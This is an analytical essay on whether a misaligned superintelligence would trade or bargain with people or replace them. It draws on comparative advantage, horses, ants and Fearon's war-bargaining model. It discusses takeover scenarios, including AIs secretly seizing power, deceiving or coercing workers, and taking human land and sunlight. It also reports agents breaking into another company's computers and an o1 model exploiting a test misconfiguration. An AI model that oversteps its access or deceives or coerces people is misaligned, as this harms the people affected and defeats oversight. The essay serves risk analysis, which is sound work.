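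Chaos does little to make an AI depend on people, because people cannot predict chaotic systems far ahead either and so have no better forecasts to offer. But it may favour agreements. An AI that cannot predict whether its miners will turn up next spring could sign a contract with them, which makes it more likely that they will.

### Whether an AI that needs people has to bargain with them

Needing people is not enough to make an AI negotiate with them. An AI that needs miners, for example, can tax them instead of paying them. It also doesn't have to tell people what their work is for. A well-paid technician who replaces cooling pumps in a data centre may not know that the AI is using the data centre to seize power.

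Even an AI that employs people honestly may have to concede very little. If ten thousand people can replace pumps and the AI needs a thousand of them, it can pay each one slightly more than their next best job would. Each technician would negotiate individually, with nobody negotiating on behalf of humanity. The technicians would have more leverage if they could refuse together, or if few others had their skills.

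Coercion becomes easier when the AI needs fewer people. Cotra especially worries about the point at which a few thousand or a few hundred would be enough, because an AI could then manage with prisoners or willing helpers. Lee doubts that the number will fall so low before robots can do everything. He argues that much of the work has to happen in particular places, so if the AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He also hopes that people would refuse to live under an AI's orders given through an earpiece, though whether they could refuse would depend on what the AI was able to do to them.

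*Self-sufficient AI* describes two ways AI systems might avoid negotiating with humans. They might manipulate or force people into building what they needed, perhaps in secret, or take over the world first and then use people for physical tasks.

### An experiment in persuasion

An AI that still needs people may be able to talk them into helping. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well commercial language models and human experts persuade people. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not reveal whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an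 AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, except for the ordinary online workers, whose best performers received £10. The last two columns of the table are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
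| 87 online workers | The best of 1,154 in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least a semi-final in a major international competition; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters | A further 8 hours of coaching, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

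The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment. Before the coaching, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points, measured the same way. The debaters' own scores improved so little that the change could be due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

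In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

If an AI persuades a mine owner to sell by giving her true reasons, and she is free to say no, she has consented. The more troubling result is that participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones, so an AI could have deceived people without arguing any less effectively.

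The effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. An AI that needed a crew to maintain its power station for ten years could not rely on a single conversation. It could talk to them every day, but the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

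Hackenburg and colleagues list other limits. The participants had volunteered for paid online surveys, and the persuaders were strangers to them. Experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than debaters, and people might respond differently face to face. The stakes were also low, since participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and a donor could lose at most a pound. Even so, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. About half of the opponents who talked to the AI still did not support the proposal, even though none had sworn to hold their position, as an owner might swear never to sell a mine.

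### What AI systems could do without people in 2026

AI agents have already acted on other people's systems without permission. METR reported in August 2026 that during a test in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes part of the response. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

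The break-in is evidence that agents can get access to computers without consent, and an AI that wanted more computing power could try to get it the same way. But the agents were running on chips and electricity that people supplied, and they could not replace a failed power supply or mine quartz. An AI that took over a thousand data centres would still need people to keep them running.

Even in AI research, which is done largely on computers, agents depended on people. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agents' time for every working day of their own. But over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities. These are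 the company's own measurements, and it used an AI to classify the tasks. Some interventions may have saved time rather than rescued a failing agent. Success rates also generally rose between January and July, so the intervention figure may quickly become outdated.

Automation of physical work is further behind. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that most humanoid robots sold today can't do much useful work, and that most buyers want them for research or marketing. Binder gives folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes as examples of what robots can now do with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Cotra mentions a recent Google DeepMind system that coped with slight disturbances in its surroundings. Repairing a burst pipe in an unmapped crawl space is much harder, and a person or a machine has to do such jobs to keep an AI running.

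### Needing people now, for a transition or permanently

Cotra names three points on the way to AI's independence from people. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything at all in it without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output. She expects AI research to pass all three points before chip and power production does. So for some years, an AI might have no use for human ideas but still depend on millions of people for physical work.

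People would still be worth something to an AI after adequacy. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI economy produces 100 with people's help. Without them, it would produce nothing today, 5 just after adequacy, 75 some time after parity and 110 at supremacy. Keeping people at work would then be worth at most 100 to the AI today, 95 just after adequacy, 25 some time after parity and nothing at supremacy. The AI would pay less than these maximums if people competed with one another for the jobs, or if it could force them to work.

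A superintelligence would need people permanently only if they supplied something no machine ever could. Lee suggests that the human hand might qualify, since it heals when cut and nobody knows how to manufacture anything like it. He points out that engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but could not build a bird that lands on a branch. But the hand's existence shows that such a thing is physically possible, so it is hard to see why a superintelligence could never make something as good. Binder mentions babysitting and singing as jobs that we may want people to keep. Those jobs could last in an economy that served human customers, but a superintelligence that only wanted to make paperclips would have no use for them. It would need people forever only if its goal included something about them.

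For most goals, then, a superintelligence would probably need people only temporarily, which leaves open what would happen to any agreement with them once the AI became stronger. How long it needs them depends partly on people, because it can't be self-sufficient until someone has built the robots and let it run the power stations. Cotra expects companies to hand over this work as soon as AI can do it, or at most a couple of years later because of regulation and other obstacles. Binder doubts that anyone could stop the handover for good. He argues that if one country kept its human workers, another would build the automated factories and grow far richer, so a lasting ban would have to hold in every country at once.

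## Whether trading with people would pay better than replacing them

An AI that could manage without people might still employ them if doing so used fewer of its resources than doing the work itself. The standard economic reason to expect this is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo worked out in the early 19th century. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another producer would, even one that makes everything faster. As long as two producers differ in what they give up, each has a comparative advantage in something, and both can gain by specialising and trading. Some writers conclude that people would always have something to sell to a superintelligence.

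### Hotdogs and buns

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* explains the idea with two invented countries, then argues that it would not protect humanity. Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania, and each country wants 30 of each.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
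| Hours to get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania gives up fewer buns per hotdog, so it has the comparative advantage in hotdogs and Freedonia has it in buns. With trade, Sylvania spends 45 hours making 45 hotdogs. Freedonia spends 16 hours making 60 buns and 9 hours making 15 hotdogs, then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Both countries end up with what they wanted, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five. They traded at two buns per hotdog, but any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 would have left both better off.

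Suppose Freedonia becomes a thousand times faster at everything. It still gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog, so both countries can still gain from the same trade. But Freedonia could now make everything it wants in about a minute and a half, and trading would save it only 3.6 seconds. If placing the order took four seconds, Freedonia would do better to make its own hotdogs. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, ignoring what it takes to deal with the other side, but that gain may be tiny.

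### What the theorem assumes

Ricardo compared trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay from an online forum, points out that this comparison makes sense only if both sides own themselves and could choose to be left alone. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine. The essay describes a variant in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal instead. He would still produce the most by giving each country the work in which it has a comparative advantage, but whether the Portuguese benefit depends on what he wants. Their outside option is now death, rather than living on what they produce themselves as in Ricardo's version.

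Yudkowsky objects to another assumption, that everyone's labour "just ontologically goes on existing". The calculation assumes the Sylvanians will be there whatever Freedonia does, but they need land to live on. To extend his example, suppose the land that supports 45 hours of Sylvanian work could support 45 hours of Freedonian work instead. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, while taking the land would give it 45 more, so Freedonia would gain more from conquest if conquest used up fewer than 44 hours. The theorem is still true, because both countries do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but Freedonia can now choose conquest as well.

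In the discussion of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reader notes that the standard model behind Ricardo's theorem also assumes that moving goods costs nothing, that the two sides' goods differ only in price, and that production has no side effects. The reader then imagines a toddler who offers to make dinner out of $77 worth of ingredients. A parent might turn the offer down at any price, because the toddler could waste the ingredients. An AI would face a similar problem if it let people work with its chips or zinc and they wasted much of the material.

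### What ants could do for us

A common argument against expecting AI to trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. The argument is usually that ants have nothing we want, and that if they did, we could just take it. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is broadly wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, check walls for leaks or smoke, carry glue into cracks, and spy. We couldn't get most of these services by force, because killing a colony would get us only its dirt and a few crumbs.

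Grace estimates what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria:

1. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms.
2. That much sugar costs around $3. The ants might want more than they eat, because foragers also feed the rest of their colony, so Grace allows $5.
3. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip an animal's carcass. If it takes three weeks to strip one weighing 1.5 kilograms, it moves about 70 grams a day.
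4. The crumbs that fall in the cafeteria each day probably weigh less than a bread roll, which is about 50 grams.

The ants could therefore do the job for about $5 a day, whereas human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. This rough estimate assumes that the carcass-stripping colony has no more than about a million ants. Even so, floors are among the places where ants have the least advantage over people, and ants would do much better inside pipes.

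In Grace's view, we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. They may also lack the concepts and memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. Some trades would need only very simple messages. For example, both sides might gain if we could tell the ants in a kitchen that we would put a plate of honey in the garden once they left. An AI could talk to people, so it would not have this communication problem with us.

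Grace accepts that an AI might want to trade with ants for longer than with people, because ants can do many things that we can't, whereas AI systems may eventually be able to do everything that people can. But she sees no reason why AI must reach that point as soon as it becomes very powerful, so people might remain useful for many specialised tasks for a while.

Readers of the essay replied that people already communicate with some useful animals and still don't trade with them in the ordinary sense. Beekeepers breed bees selectively, calm them with smoke, and replace their honey with corn syrup, which is closer to taxation than to negotiation. Other readers defended small exchanges, such as giving a dog a treat for behaving well. The dog does get something in return, but its owner also decides where it lives and whether it breeds. Communication makes trade possible, but it also makes it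 easier to give orders.

### Four conditions for trading with ants

One reader's reply sets out four conditions that would all have to hold for trade with ant colonies to work:

1. People could communicate with the colonies cheaply.
2. The colonies kept their bargains.
3. People could find useful tasks that the colonies would do reliably.
4. People could not make a technology that did the same tasks with fewer resources. This includes engineering new ants that ate less and demanded a smaller share of the gains.

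The reader argues that the condition about technology would not hold between a superintelligence and people, because machines could use fewer resources to do anything a person can do. In *The Matrix*, machines use people to generate electricity. They could instead pay people to pedal generators, and some people would probably accept, but this would be a very inefficient way to generate power.

Whether the condition holds depends on the AI's technology. It probably holds for ants today, since engineers can't yet build a robot as small, cheap and reliable as an ant. Similarly, an AI without advanced robots could not yet replace a technician who repairs cooling pumps. The reader's claim is more plausible for an AI with mature technology, because human bodies did not evolve to repair pumps, and a purpose-built machine would not need to sleep or raise children. But the pedalling example does not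 show that machines would become cheaper at every task, or how soon that would happen.

The condition about keeping bargains may also fail. Another reader suggests that if 1% of people chose to smash the AI's robots instead of doing their jobs, hiring people might not be worth it. The AI could vet its workers, but this would add to the cost of employing them.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people would slow a superintelligence down at almost any task. Teams of people and AIs play chess better than people alone but worse than AIs alone, and doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. If adding a person makes the result worse, comparative advantage gives the AI no reason to trade with them. But chess and diagnosis consist mostly of thinking, so they are weaker evidence about whether a person could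 usefully carry parts to a machine while the AI is busy elsewhere.

### Work that scarce computing power leaves over

The economist Noah Smith has a more direct argument for continued trade, which *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes and criticises. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks most people might still have well-paid jobs because something, such as chip production, will always limit how many AIs can run at once. AI would therefore do the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argued similarly in 2026 that scarce computing power forces machines to specialise and leaves judgement, physical presence and improvisation to people.

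Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing either to do research worth $1,000 or to do ten hours of a bookkeeper's work (the figures are invented). For each of those ten hours of work, it gives up $100 of research. It would therefore gain by paying a person anything less than $100 an hour to do the bookkeeping, even though the AI is much faster at it. This is an example of comparative advantage, and it shows that human labour can become more valuable when an AI has more valuable work to do.

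A bookkeeper's work becomes less valuable to the AI as chips become more plentiful. If there is so much computing power that one more hour of it would add research worth only 10, a bookkeeper's hour is worth at most 1 to the AI. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reports a similar result from Restrepo's model of economic growth. In that model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's work, and workers' share of total income approaches zero as computing power expands.

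Some work might hold its value longer. Moravec's paradox is that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, often take far more computation than mathematics or logic. When *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds this difference to Restrepo's calculation, people keep some physical jobs for a long time, and indefinitely if the supply of computing power stops growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead separates work by how easy it is to measure. Pay for measurable work falls towards the cost of computing, while pay for work in unpredictable, unstructured settings rises with the productivity of the whole economy. That higher pay could disappear if someone found a way to measure such work digitally, because it would then be cheap to automate.

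*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* raises several practical problems with Smith's argument. Patients may not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon has a higher success rate, and a company may not want a person to drive its van. An AI may finish many jobs faster than it could explain them to a person. The jobs may also change too quickly for people to learn them.

The most serious problem is competition for resources. Smith himself writes that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or even food. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI may use. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that this is a prediction about politics and no longer rests on comparative advantage. The prediction also assumes that governments could enforce the limits. They might be able to enforce them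 on companies, but a misaligned superintelligence might ignore the limits.

Comparative advantage therefore guarantees a person work, but not work that pays for food, a point made in the discussion around *AGI will not make labor worthless*. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* thinks a superintelligence would probably hire people for some tasks, but doubts that it would pay them enough to live on except during a transition. The reader finds it very implausible that there would be enough such work for everyone, or that it would last.

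### Why horses lost their jobs

Horses are the usual example of workers replaced by better technology. In 2012, the economics blog Marginal Revolution asked where the theory of comparative advantage fails to fit them, in *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* Demand for draught horses fell as tractors spread, especially in the United States after the First World War and in Europe after the Second, and owners sold many horses for slaughter. According to a reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the United States had around 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959, and now has about 6.65 million. The reader suggests that people who no longer need horses for transport keep them because they enjoy riding.

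Horses could still pull carts in 1959, and that may well have been their comparative advantage, but their work had to be worth more than their upkeep. Tractors should have made feed cheaper by helping farmers grow it and leaving fewer horses to eat it. But one contributor to an online discussion suggests that the other costs, such as stables, vets and the farmer's time, stayed about the same while the value of the horse's work fell.

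Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, responds to the comparison between people and horses, which many had used against his earlier argument that AI would not make human labour worthless. He argues that they differ in three ways. Engines could replace horses completely, but AI is not a perfect substitute for people. People, unlike horses, can become more productive by using new technology and capital. People also own the AIs and will spend part of the proceeds on things that other people make.

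These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary automation will do to workers what the tractor did to horses. They apply less well to a misaligned superintelligence. Nobody would effectively own it, so its gains need not reach human customers. It could also keep the best technology and capital for itself. Tabarrok's remaining reason, that AI can't do everything people do, may hold only until the AI has good enough robots.

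Yudkowsky uses horses to show that comparative advantage does not guarantee survival. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* reaches the same conclusion but argues that the theorem never applied to horses, because they could not opt out of working for their owners. People can opt out now, but whether they still could after a superintelligence appeared would depend on how much power it had over them, so the horse comparison cannot settle whether they could.

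### Furs, land and the limits of trade

The European colonisation of the Americas is a closer comparison in one way, since both sides were people who could make agreements. Yudkowsky writes that Ricardo's law does not show that Europe could have become richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because Native Americans' labour was not necessarily more profitable than the land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* corrects the wording: Ricardo's law does show that Europeans could gain from peaceful trade compared with staying at home, but they might have gained even more by taking the land. A conqueror may take both the land and the labour, and the people he conquers may die if he can't command their labour.

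In another online discussion, a writer claimed that Europeans did not trade much with Native Americans. A critic called this "wildly mistaken" and cited the trade in furs and deerskins, the large areas of the United States that settlers bought from tribes, and the use of wampum (shell beads) as legal currency at times in Massachusetts. The writer replied that the trade was still very minor compared with the theft.

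The critic's examples are good evidence that a large difference in power doesn't rule out trade, but they don't show that trade protects the weaker side. Some of the agreements may not count as negotiation, because the stronger side sometimes imposed them or lied about the terms. Europeans could buy furs from people and later take their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the relative strength of two groups changes, and that one group may stop respecting the other's property. Even if an AI had bought zinc from people for thirty years, that would not show that it would keep buying it.

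### When trade beats replacement

The disagreement comes down to four quantities:

- P is what people produce for the AI.
- W is what it pays them.
- R is what their land, energy and materials would yield if the AI used them in some other way.
- C is the cost of taking them.

Trade is better for the AI than replacement only if P − W > R − C. W excludes the food that people grow for themselves, because R already includes what the AI gives up by leaving them their fields.

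The figures below are invented. People are equally productive in all three cases and receive the same pay.

| | Few robots | Many robots | Many robots, costly takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, people's output for the AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| W, their pay | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **P − W, gain from trade** | **60** | **60** | **60** |
| R, yield of their resources in other uses | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| C, cost of taking them | 30 | 30 | 100 |
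| **R − C, gain from replacement** | **20** | **120** | **50** |
| Better for the AI | Trade | Replacement | Trade |

With few robots, the AI cannot do much with the land, so it trades. With many robots, it would still gain 60 from trade, as expected from Ricardo's theorem, but it would gain twice as much by replacing people. It goes back to trading if winning a conflict over the land would use up enough of that gain. Similarly, Thompson's AI keeps buying zinc when people would punish it for theft.

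The gain from trade can also disappear without any change in R or C. People have to live, so in the long run W must cover whatever they need beyond what they grow themselves. If cheaper machines reduced P from 100 to 30 while people still needed 40, the AI would lose 10 by employing them. It might then leave them alone if taking their resources cost more than they would yield. The inequality also compares only trade and replacement. An AI that preferred trade to replacement could still do better by forcing people to work.

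Taking the land, like buying factories, has an upfront cost and pays off only over a long enough period. Suppose trade would bring in 60 a year, the land would yield 65 a year in other uses, and the takeover would cost 100. Replacing people would then bring in only 5 more a year than trading with them, so it would come out ahead only after twenty years.

Better technology could favor either trade or replacement. In an online discussion of mosquitoes, one participant argued that if mosquitoes could make agreements, people would gladly give them stored animal blood in exchange for an end to biting. Another replied that people may soon be able to wipe them out. The first answered that progress would also make stored blood cheaper, so anyone who expects people to choose extermination must explain why its cost would fall faster. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who predicts that an AI would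 replace people, and they can probably answer if the AI can build a better worker with the same resources.

### The price of a little sunlight

Some optimists argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky answers with a calculation about a hypothetical AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and has to decide whether to leave a hole so that light can still reach Earth.

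1. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6.4 million metres, so its area is πr².
2. At Earth's distance d, about 150 billion metres, sunlight has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd².
3. Earth therefore intercepts r²/4d² of the Sun's output, which is about 4.5 × 10^−10, or less than half a billionth.

Yudkowsky compares this with the wealth of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he will not send it to a stranger merely because he can afford it.

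The figure assumes that the hole follows Earth around its orbit. If the shell were fixed in place, the AI would have to leave a thin band open all the way around it. It would then lose about 0.004% of its sunlight, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is about $7 million. The calculation also leaves out Earth's metals and rock, which the AI might want as well. But the argument does not depend on the exact size of the loss, because an agent that wants as much energy as possible and gives people no weight has no reason to give up even a little sunlight for them.

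Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to the hope that people could buy the sunlight. He compares this to trying to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault might value the biscuit at more than $77, but he won't pay that much if he can get one more cheaply elsewhere. People would have to produce more value for the AI with their share of the sunlight than the AI could produce with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

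He later explained that he was refuting only the argument from the size of the Solar System. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit if he wanted one, and a superintelligence that cared about people could easily keep them alive, even if the Solar System were not large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

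The calculation also assumes that the AI would always have a use for more energy. Yudkowsky thinks at least some superintelligences would, because a company whose AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would consider it a failure and build another. An AI that wanted little might also find it easiest to build a more ambitious one to serve it. To illustrate where training leads, he describes a security test in which an early version of o1, an OpenAI model, had to get a secret piece of text by breaking into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a misconfiguration that gave it control of the software running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program that output the text. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence on an assigned task, but weaker evidence that an AI would want all the available sunlight, because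 the model was looking for only one piece of text.

The loss is also small enough that trade with people could make up for it. If the AI's income were worth a trillion units a year, leaving Earth its sunlight would cost about 450 units a year. What people supplied would need to be worth only that much more than they charged, provided the AI couldn't get the same thing for less. Even a slight concern for people could be enough to make the AI leave Earth its sunlight without any trade.

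## Whether an agent that could win by force would settle

An AI that would gain more from seizing people's resources than from trading with them might still not attack. Even a side that is sure to win would use up machines and time by fighting, and might wreck some of what it wanted. If both sides can foresee roughly how a fight would end, they could agree on a similar division beforehand and avoid those losses. Political scientists developed this argument for wars between states, and several writers have applied it to AI.

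### The bargaining range

Wars are destructive, yet they keep happening. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that a full explanation of a war must show what kept the two sides from agreeing on the eventual outcome without fighting, since both would have gained more that way. In his view, it is not enough to show that each side expected to gain from the war.

In his example, two players have to divide $100. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

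The same calculation works for an AI and humanity, if humanity can act as one player. Suppose they dispute resources worth 100 units. The AI would win a fight with probability p, and the winner would take everything. The AI would lose cA units by fighting and humanity would lose cH, whichever side won.

1. Fighting is worth 100p − cA to the AI, on average.
2. It is worth 100(1 − p) − cH to people.
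3. If people get a share h, the AI keeps 100 − h. The AI prefers this to fighting as long as h is less than 100(1 − p) + cA.
4. People prefer it as long as h is more than 100(1 − p) − cH, or more than zero if that figure is negative.

The shares between these two limits make up the bargaining range. With p = 0.6, cA = 15 and cH = 20, fighting is worth 45 to the AI and 20 to people, and the fight would use up the other 35. A settlement could give people anything from 20 to 55. Their share would depend on who bargained better, and a superintelligence might push it close to 20.

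A stronger AI would have less reason to be generous.

| AI's chance of winning | What fighting costs the AI | What fighting is worth to the AI | The most people could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 45 | 55 |
| 90% | 5 | 85 | 15 |
| 99% | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

In every row, both sides prefer some settlement to fighting. As the AI gets stronger, settling remains rational for it as long as fighting would cause it any loss, but what people get from the settlement shrinks towards nothing. Of the losses from fighting, only the AI's raise the most that people can get. If people would lose 90 in a war instead of 20, the AI would offer no more than before, and they would be willing to accept less.

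Many of these settlements would not count as negotiation. If people own all 100 units and sign away 60 because the AI threatens war, they are being coerced. Fearon's model gives a good reason to expect that an AI would avoid an unnecessary fight, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI would need anyone's free agreement, because a threat that people give in to also avoids a fight.

### Barnett's case for settlement

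Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks misaligned AIs are more likely to settle with people than exterminate them. He rejects the idea that a much stronger party has no reason to deal with a weaker one. He gives the example of paying mosquitoes in stored blood, which he thinks fails only because mosquitoes, unlike AIs and people, cannot make agreements.

He calls a violent seizure of power by AIs unlikely rather than impossible. He has far fewer objections to AIs gaining power gradually, through legal rights and voluntary trade, and expects that people would then live comfortably on dividends, welfare payments, donations and the sale of what they own. He also doubts that "an ASI", a single artificial superintelligence, is a meaningful concept. His prediction is therefore mainly about AIs under constraints and is harder to apply to a maximal agent.

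An online essay in the same spirit describes how this might work. AIs that could own property and earn wages could buy what they wanted. A plot to take over the world might fail, and the more allies it needed, the more likely someone would be to expose it. Each AI would also expect newer models to overtake it eventually, so it would have a reason to oppose any precedent for robbing the old and weak. This is all plausible for many AIs of similar strength, but an AI that could defeat all the others together would have little to fear from exposure or precedent.

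One of Barnett's critics accepts that the two sides would probably negotiate, but argues that people could demand at most what the AI would lose by exterminating them. Barnett has suggested that people might live well on a very small share, and the critic takes 0.01% as an example. That might be plenty once the economy had spread through the Solar System. At the beginning, though, Earth would be nearly everything there was to divide, and an AI that wanted to expand would also lose the most from delay then.

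The critic estimates that housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take over 5% of the world's land. This is slightly too high, because 8.2 billion people would need 6.3 million square kilometres, about 4.2% of all land, or 4.7% without Antarctica. But even 4.2% is 420 times 0.01%, and farming alone now takes up about a third of all land. More efficient farms could reduce that, though not immediately.

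An AI that had a 99% chance of winning and would lose 1 unit by fighting would leave people at most 2 units out of 100. If land were all that mattered, and the AI valued every square kilometre equally, that share would be too small to house the present population. The comparison is rough, because an AI might value sunny desert more than rainy farmland. A deal that kept only a fraction of humanity alive could also fall within the bargaining range.

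People could ask for more if they could do more damage. The critic doubts that even all the world's nuclear weapons would be enough of a threat against an AI that had spread too widely for anyone to switch off. Even Barnett told the critic that, if AI transformed the world this century, he would put the chance of misaligned AI directly causing human extinction at around 5%.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

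Fearon gives three reasons why rational sides might fight even when a deal would be better for both: private information, goods that can't be divided, and commitment problems. Barnett argues there is no good reason to expect any of these between people and AI.

Private information can hide the bargaining range. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of winning, as in the first example, but people think it has only 20%. They believe fighting is worth 80 − 20 = 60 to them, but the AI will leave them at most 55. According to Fearon, two fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, one must know something the other doesn't. The AI could tell people what it knows, but if it explained how it would shut down their power stations, they could repair the weakness. An AI with no such plan would also have a reason to claim it had one, so people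 could not just take its word.

The AI's ignorance can be just as dangerous. Suppose it makes a single final offer without knowing whether people would lose 5 or 35 in a war, and each is equally likely. People would accept no less than 35 if they would lose 5, and no less than 5 if they would lose 35.

- If the AI offers 35, people accept for certain and it keeps 65.
- If it offers 5, people accept half the time and it keeps 95. The other half of the time they fight, which is worth 45 to it. The average is 70.

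The AI does better with the low offer, even though this means a 50% chance of war. Asking people first wouldn't help, because they would claim to have little to lose whether or not it was true. In a more general version of this game, Fearon proves that talking beforehand changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

A superintelligence might estimate people's losses accurately enough not to need such a gamble. People would still find it hard to judge the AI. It could demonstrate its power, but Barnett's critic points out that a convincing demonstration might do a great deal of harm, and at some point might leave the AI worse off than a war would. An AI that was still growing might also prefer people to underestimate it.

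### Things that nobody can divide

Some disputes seem to leave no room for compromise. Fearon mentions the quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. Control of an AI's off-switch looks similar, since people either can or can't shut the AI down.

Fearon finds this explanation for war the least convincing of the three. The sides can usually pay each other, bring other issues into the deal, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. Suppose the switch is worth 100 to each side, and they hold a lottery that the AI has a 60% chance of winning. The lottery is worth 60 to the AI and 40 to people, compared with 45 and 20 from fighting. Powell (2006) likewise shows that even when the thing in dispute cannot be split, there are still settlements both sides would prefer to fighting. But a lottery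 only works if the loser accepts the result, and an AI that lost might fight anyway.

Human survival is harder to divide. If people need at least 5 of the 100 units to stay alive, a share of 2 is almost worthless to them. They could instead ask for a 40% chance of 5 units, and the AI would still give up 2 units on average. Both sides might prefer that lottery to a war, but there would still be a 60% chance that everyone died.

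### A promise that the AI would later break

A commitment problem arises when one side will later have both the power and the motive to break its promise. It can arise even if both sides understand each other correctly and the AI wishes it could bind itself.

Suppose people and the AI have 100 units to divide every year for four years, and the winner of a war would get everything from then on. In the first year, the AI has a 60% chance of winning, with the same losses from fighting as in the first example. From the second year on, it has a 99% chance, and its losses from fighting would be only 1 unit.

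1. If people fight in the first year, they have a 40% chance of winning 400 units and lose 20 in the fighting. This is worth 140 to them.
2. The same war is worth 240 − 15 = 225 to the AI.
3. A deal that gave people 40 units a year would bring them 160 over the four years and leave the AI with 240. Both would prefer it to war.
4. At the start of the second year, 300 units remain. Fighting for them is now worth 297 − 1 = 296 to the AI, while keeping its promise would bring it 180. It would therefore insist on new terms, leaving people at most 4 units for the remaining three years.
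5. People can foresee this in the first year. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units at once, they could count on no more than 104 in total, which is less than the 140 they expect from fighting. So they fight.

If there were only two years to divide, the AI could keep the peace by giving people all 100 from the first year, which is more than the 60 that fighting would be worth to them. An upfront transfer is less adequate when the future is longer, because people have more to lose later and the AI has no more to give now.

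Fearon's own version of this model goes on forever. The side that is growing weaker attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

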